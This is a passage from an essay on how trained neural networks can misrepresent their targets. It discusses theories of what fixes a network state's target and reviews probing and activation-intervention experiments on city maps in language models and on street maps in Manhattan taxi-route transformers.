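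With an account that doesn't require success, we may be able to determine that a state represents Warsaw, but not whether it ought to have represented Kraków. To judge that, we need a standard, which the model's robust behaviour doesn't supply. The model's answer of "Warsaw" is equally robust whether we count it as a success or a failure.

### Tasks that people assign

Users and developers can supply a standard. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), an abstract for a philosophy and psychology conference, argues that a system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. ("Etiological" functions depend on history.) A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text.

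Engineers don't know what the parts of a network do, and the abstract cites an argument by Hurshman (2024) that the parts therefore lack functions based on people's intentions. It replies that a part has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to the whole system's purpose. For example, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because minerals in it formed tiny plates that resist fractures. No Roman could have known this, but according to the abstract, forming the plates was still the minerals' function.

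On this account, the target of the state for Warsaw is Poland's actual capital if people use the model to find out about capitals and the state contributes by representing the capital of the country in question. The state then becomes an error on the day the capital moves, regardless of what the reviewers believed or what the training text contained. According to the abstract, researchers who study a network's internal states usually want to predict or prevent failures in its present use, and deployment functions suit this purpose better than facts about training.

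The target can also differ from the purpose of the whole system, as it could on the training account. Suppose someone uses a model to write wrong but plausible answers for a multiple-choice question about a country's capital. The model might use a state that represents the real capital to avoid listing that city. The system's purpose is to produce false answers, but this state serves that purpose by being accurate, so its target is still the truth.

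The account is harder to apply to a part that has never contributed anything. If a network always links Armenia to Vienna, its state for Armenia's capital has never helped anyone find the right answer. We can say that this state malfunctions only if we group it with the states for other countries, which do help. In the abstract, a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, which also requires some way of sorting parts into kinds. We could reasonably group states by a subspace that carries the right capital for most countries, but it takes experiments to show that a network has one.

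Different people can also use the same model for different purposes. A teacher may ask it for the capital of Poland, while a linguist uses it to estimate what most people would write. If the model produces the same activation for both, and that activation represents a wrong answer that most people would write, it is an error for the teacher but correct for the linguist. Cummins can accept this because he assigns targets to occasions of use, not to types of state. It would be more worrying if the state's content also changed from one user to the next.

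A user can even change the target within a text. A model that reads "Australia: Sydney; Nigeria: Lagos; Turkey:" should continue with "Istanbul", the largest city, but if someone asks it for Turkey's capital, it should say "Ankara". *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that models may acquire functions that involve the world while processing a text, as in this example. But the network may have one lasting function, such as continuing a list by its rule, instead of gaining a new one with each prompt. The text would then supply the rule, just as the chess program's variable for a line of play helps to set the target of POSITION_AFTER_M.

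Other writers appeal to the people who make the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning of a model's outputs to its designers' intentions, because it denies that the model's use of names is connected to the chains of communication through which people's names refer. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model directly represents a class of appropriate text that its makers construct, rather than the world. Applied to targets, his view makes "Warsaw" an error if the makers count only true answers about capitals as appropriate, but not if they count whatever an ordinary speaker would say.

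All of these accounts make a network's targets depend on human minds. The regress that worried Shea is less of a problem for them, because a theory about artefacts can take for granted the thoughts of the people who make and use them. But such a theory wouldn't apply to a rat, so anyone who wants a single account of targets for brains and networks will prefer one based on training or learning.

Jacqueline Harding takes the most practical approach in her 2023 account of representation in language models. She is content to stipulate the task instead of looking for one "that is independent of human interpretation" (a phrase Williams quotes). An experimenter decides, for example, that the model is supposed to name capitals, chooses a measure of how well it does so, and checks whether changing an internal state makes it do worse.

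This lets research proceed without a theory of functions, and it makes the source of the standard explicit. But what counts as an error then depends on the stipulation. One laboratory could score the model against a current list of capitals and another against a survey of what people write. After Poland's change of capital, the first would report that the state for Warsaw is wrong and the second that it is right, even if they agreed about every activation they had measured.

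## How could an experiment show that a network misrepresents its target?

Suppose the chess program loses from a winning position, and a programmer looks through its memory to find out why. The matrix stored under CURRENT_POSITION describes P3, but the pieces on the board were arranged differently. She can read the matrix without looking at the board, because the layout of its cells is the same in every game. She can tell from how the rest of the program uses the variable what the matrix was supposed to describe. The losing move would have been sensible at P3, so the wrong matrix explains the mistake.

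To show the same thing in a trained network, an experiment needs:

1. a way of reading a state's content that doesn't assume what its target is
2. separate evidence of the target
3. a mismatch between content and target that predicts the network's mistakes.

To show that a network misrepresents its target, an experimenter should be able to predict which wrong output a particular wrong state will lead to, and to prevent the mistake by correcting the state. A mismatch between a state's content and its target is not enough, because the network may not be using that state. A correlation between wrong states and wrong outputs is not enough either, because a confusing input could cause both.

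### Probes trained on correct labels

Researchers usually train a probe on correct labels. If a network follows a bus along its route, they might record the activation *v* at each stop and label it with the bus's actual stop, *D*(*w*). They then adjust the probe *g* until *g*(*v*) equals *D*(*w*) as often as possible, which means they choose the reading on which the network makes the fewest errors. This procedure searches for the structure the state would have if it matched its target, so it can't provide an independent measure of content.

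Suppose the network swaps the Market and the Library. When the bus is at the Market, the network is in a state that its later layers treat as the Library, so it announces the wrong next stop. A probe trained on correct labels will learn to label that state "Market", and may get a perfect score. The bus map had the same problem, because its dots could be paired with the stops in 24 ways. Here, the probe's training picks the pairing that makes the map accurate.

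Very simple probes have less freedom to do this. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that Llama-2 models represent the locations of places linearly, so a probe can read a location by multiplying each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Such a probe applies one rule to every city. If it is right about thousands of cities but puts Canberra, which was not in the probe's training set, near Perth, the network may have Canberra in the wrong place, or it may just carry very little information about Canberra. The probe would also miss an error that affected every city in the same way. For example, if the network had east and west reversed everywhere, the probe would reverse them back.

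Li and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a probe may find a map that was already in the data. They therefore count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the network's input. Even if a map of cities is learned in this sense, its target might be the way people write about places rather than the places themselves, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which.

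### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) asks when part of a language model represents a property of the text it is processing, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

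Harding has three conditions for activations to represent a property: information, use and misrepresentation. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

The experimenter uses probes to test whether the model contains some information. She then tests whether the model uses that information by intervening on it and checking whether the model does worse on a chosen measure. For instance, if the model starts choosing between "is" and "are" at random after she erases what the probe was reading, it was probably using that information.

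Showing misrepresentation requires a more specific intervention. An experimenter could change the activations until the probe's output is "singular", without changing the sentence, then check whether the model continues with "is". In a 2018 study of grammatical agreement, Giulianelli, Harding and others had already used a probe to work out how to change activations.

If the model does write "is", the result looks like a mismatch between content and target, because the activation represents the subject as singular when it was supposed to represent the number of "keys". The mismatch also predicts the mistake, but the experimenter produced the mismatch. Similarly, holding a match under a thermometer shows that it can misread a room's temperature, but not that it ever has. Harding's condition requires only that misrepresentation be possible, so a network could meet it without ever having misrepresented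 anything on its own.

The target in this example comes from the task the experimenter chose. This matters little for grammar, because everyone agrees that a verb should match its subject, but it would matter more if the task were to name Poland's capital.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its own purposes, although it has a similar test for use, which checks whether a model's behaviour gets worse as its belief becomes less accurate. Yetman argues against the condition more directly. He thinks Harding adopted it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. In his view neither explains anything by itself, so a test for whether something is a representation doesn't need to mention misrepresentation.

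Yetman is right that an explanation of a wrong output must include whatever uses the wrong state, as well as the state itself. But his argument is about what counts as a representation. Someone who already accepts that a state represents a city may still want to know whether it represents the wrong city.

### Williams's test

Williams proposes an experiment that could provide evidence of a state's target. It would test whether a network relies on an internal structure because the structure matches the world or because it matches the statistics of words. Usually it matches both. For example, Paris is the capital of France and also the French city that texts mention most. But texts mention Sydney more often than Australia's capital, Canberra, and Lagos more often than Nigeria's capital, Abuja.

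An experimenter could therefore change the activations for Australia and Nigeria to fit either the real capitals or the most-named cities more closely, and see which change improves the network's performance more. Loosening the fit that the network relies on should also harm performance more than loosening the other. Williams thinks that pre-training sets the task of producing probable output and that fine-tuning on human ratings sets the task of producing true output, so he would measure performance by probability if the network has only been pre-trained and by truth if it has also been fine-tuned.

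In the example of the geographers and tourists, tourists write three quarters of the texts and always name Sydney as the capital, while geographers write the rest and always name Canberra. Imagine two networks, each with a state so undecided between the cities that a small change could move it either way. In one network, the state's target is the capital, and later layers use the state only when a geographer is writing. In the other, the target is the most-named city, and later layers use the state whoever is writing.

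| What the state is for | Change to the state | Probability of the right next word | Truth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, used only for geographers | Towards Canberra | Rises | Rises |
| Capital, used only for geographers | Towards Sydney | Falls | Falls |
| Most-named city, used for every writer | Towards Canberra | Falls | Rises |
| Most-named city, used for every writer | Towards Sydney | Rises | Falls |

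The two networks give opposite results when we measure performance by probability. The test can then show that a state is supposed to match the actual capital, even in a network whose overall task is to predict text. If we measure performance by truth instead, moving the state towards Canberra helps both networks, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

This is a problem for using the test on fine-tuned models, where Williams recommends measuring truth. He could reply that if a model's task is to give true answers, then any state that leads to them does succeed because it matches the capitals. But then our evidence about the target comes from his account of the task, and the experiment adds little.

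The test also doesn't determine the state's content, so we would still need a way to read it. We could train a probe only on countries such as France and Japan, where the capital is also the most-named city, so that the labels are correct whichever of the two the state is supposed to match. If the probe then outputs "Sydney" for Australia, and Williams's test indicates that the state's target is the capital, we would have found a mismatch that our choice of labels didn't create. We could also predict further mistakes, such as the network saying that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney, and check whether changing the state's content to Canberra corrects them.

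However, a network might represent the capital and the best-known city in different subspaces. A probe trained on France and Japan, where the two are the same city, could then pick up either one or a mixture, and we would have to separate them before trusting the probe's output for Australia.

### Moving cities on an internal map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) came close to running such an experiment. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models that were small even at the time, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They then used the probes to change the activation for each city in small steps, moving the reading either toward the city's real location or away from it.

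Chen and colleagues had GPT-Neo complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and changed the activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12. Eighty steps towards the city's real location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while 80 steps away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing nearly as well as it could, so better information about location made little difference.

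The fall is large but hard to interpret, because eighty steps in the wrong direction may produce an activation unlike anything the later layers normally receive. That could make the answer wrong whatever the activation represents. Testing random changes of a similar size would provide a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues made such a comparison in a separate experiment, where random noise had no effect on accuracy, but they don't describe one for the sentence completions.

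In a more specific test within that separate experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the activations in GPT-Neo's last layer. They then changed the model's activation for Tokyo to fit the location of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. So the false location predicted the direction of the mistake. However, this evidence comes from a classifier the researchers added, not from GPT-Neo's own output.

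Williams thinks the researchers should have measured whether the answers were probable, not whether they were true, because neither model was trained on human ratings. He also objects that they changed only the fit with real geography. To show that the models rely on that fit, the researchers would also need to change the fit with word statistics and compare the effects.

For most cities, the true country is presumably also the most probable one, so measuring probability might not change the figures much. The missing comparison is more serious, because a change that moves Tokyo towards Buenos Aires on a map may also move the word "Tokyo" towards words that occur in texts about Argentina. In any case, these experiments were about errors that the researchers caused, and were not designed to find out whether GPT-Neo already had some city in the wrong place.

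### A street map drawn from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for errors that networks had learned for themselves. They turned the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides into lists of directions, each naming the start and destination and then giving moves such as "north" or "south-west". One set of lists followed the shortest routes, another followed routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third followed random routes. The researchers trained transformers on each set to predict the next move, without giving them a map.

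The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. In all three models, nearly every predicted move was legal, meaning that a street led that way, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

But the models did worse on a test that compared two routes to the same intersection. If the destination is also the same, the streets ahead don't depend on how the taxi got there, so a model should accept the same continuations after both routes. The model trained on random routes passed about half the time, and the other two passed at most 10 per cent of the time.

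Vafa and colleagues also asked the random-route model for directions between 6,400 pairs of places and drew the map that its answers implied. They kept all the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over buildings and other streets. To test whether occasional errors by a model with an accurate map could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the rate at which the model made them. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one.

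Finally, they forced the models to make detours by sometimes making them take the legal move they ranked lowest. With detours 10 per cent of the time, only 6 per cent of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. The random-route model was much more robust, with 51 per cent of its routes valid even with detours 75 per cent of the time.

The reconstructed map summarizes the model's mistakes well, but it doesn't show what any internal state represents. To draw it, we have to assume that each wrong move correctly follows some street on the model's own map. This raises the same difficulty as chess and schess, since it treats every mistake as correct use of a strange map.

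A driver who has a perfect map but has lost track of where she is will make some turns that fit no real street. A map based on her turns would be as odd as the one Vafa and colleagues drew. Their comparison with random errors doesn't rule out that the network is like this driver. Her errors aren't random, because she makes turns that would be right where she thinks she is.

Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by the sequences a network produces, so by their definition the network has failed to recover one. Li and colleagues, whose definition concerns internal states, point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a long list of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game. A network can therefore produce correct outputs without having a model of its target, or incorrect outputs despite having one.

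*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the taxi test to reduce this problem. It used only trips that didn't require longer planning than the training trips, so that poor planning would be less likely to cause an inconsistent map. But it still built the map from the network's outputs.

### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-route model's activations over many visits to each intersection, which gave them one direction in activation space for each of about 4,500 intersections. On new rides, they inferred the taxi's location from the direction closest to the current activation. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this worked at least 90 per cent of the time.

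To look for streets, they added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, then changed the activation to represent another intersection that was also one move away but required a different move. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model produced the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never produced that move without the change, and it did so in only 8 per cent of cases when the change used the direction for a random intersection. So the model seems to have a fairly accurate map and to use it.

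Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to a failure to keep track of the taxi's position. The model has to fit thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for its real position weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. These late, distant states made up 5.4 per cent of all states but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves.

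In Cummins's terms, the error lies in applying the vehicle for the other intersection, not in the vehicle itself. The same is true of the chess program's matrix for P3.

There is quite strong evidence that the mismatch predicts the mistake. When the researchers added the direction for a wrong intersection to states from trips that had been going well, the model's preferred move became illegal in up to 48 per cent of cases. All of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. Adding the direction for the real intersection never had this effect, and a random direction had it in 12 per cent of cases at the highest strength. Correcting the state by reinforcing the taxi's real position throughout each trip raised the share of trips with no illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on trips with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so poor tracking of position may not be the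 whole explanation.

Not all the failures are clear cases of misrepresentation. In about a quarter of them, the strongest signal is for a wrong intersection whose direction is fairly similar to that of the right one, and removing this signal cuts the probability of an illegal move by 55 per cent. In another 29 per cent, the strongest wrong signal has little in common with the right one, and removing it cuts that probability by only 34 per cent. This second kind of state may have no definite content, rather than definite content that is wrong.

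The method for reading content is not fully independent of the target, because the researchers labelled the activations with the taxi's real positions before averaging them. But the averages come from ordinary trips, and the model's later layers respond to each direction as if the taxi were at the corresponding intersection. So each direction has a content that can differ from the taxi's position on a difficult trip. A use theorist could say that the set *S* that fixes the content includes the ordinary trips but not the difficult ones. Cummins might object that the reading depends partly on use, although the test with streets provides some evidence of a matching structure.

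The target is easier to identify here than in a language model that answers questions about Poland. The starting point and the moves determine where the taxi is, so there is no difference between what the text implies and what is true. But the state's target might instead be only which moves are legal, since that is what the model needs to predict the next one.

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions in this model. Beckmann and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also found evidence that sequence models group together situations that allow the same next moves. When the taxi model slips from one such intersection to another, its next move is still legal, and it can often recover its position soon afterwards. Whether the slip is an error depends on the target, as it did for the frog that snapped at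 a pellet. It is a harmless error if the target is the taxi's position, but no error if the target is the set of legal moves.

How the model tracks its position favours the stricter target. Two intersections may allow the same moves but lead to different streets, so a record of legal moves would not determine where the taxi will be next. Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from the model's earlier states on trips of 27 to 34 moves, and their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. The model was therefore using its earlier positions to work out the present one, which it can do only if the earlier states represent the right intersections.

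These results don't apply to all the taxi models. In the two trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Vafa and colleagues may therefore be right that those models have no coherent map of Manhattan, even though one of them nearly always finds the shortest route. But that wouldn't show that the models misrepresent the streets. Both have an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which may largely take the place of a map. To call their map wrong, we would need evidence that some state inside them is supposed to be a map.
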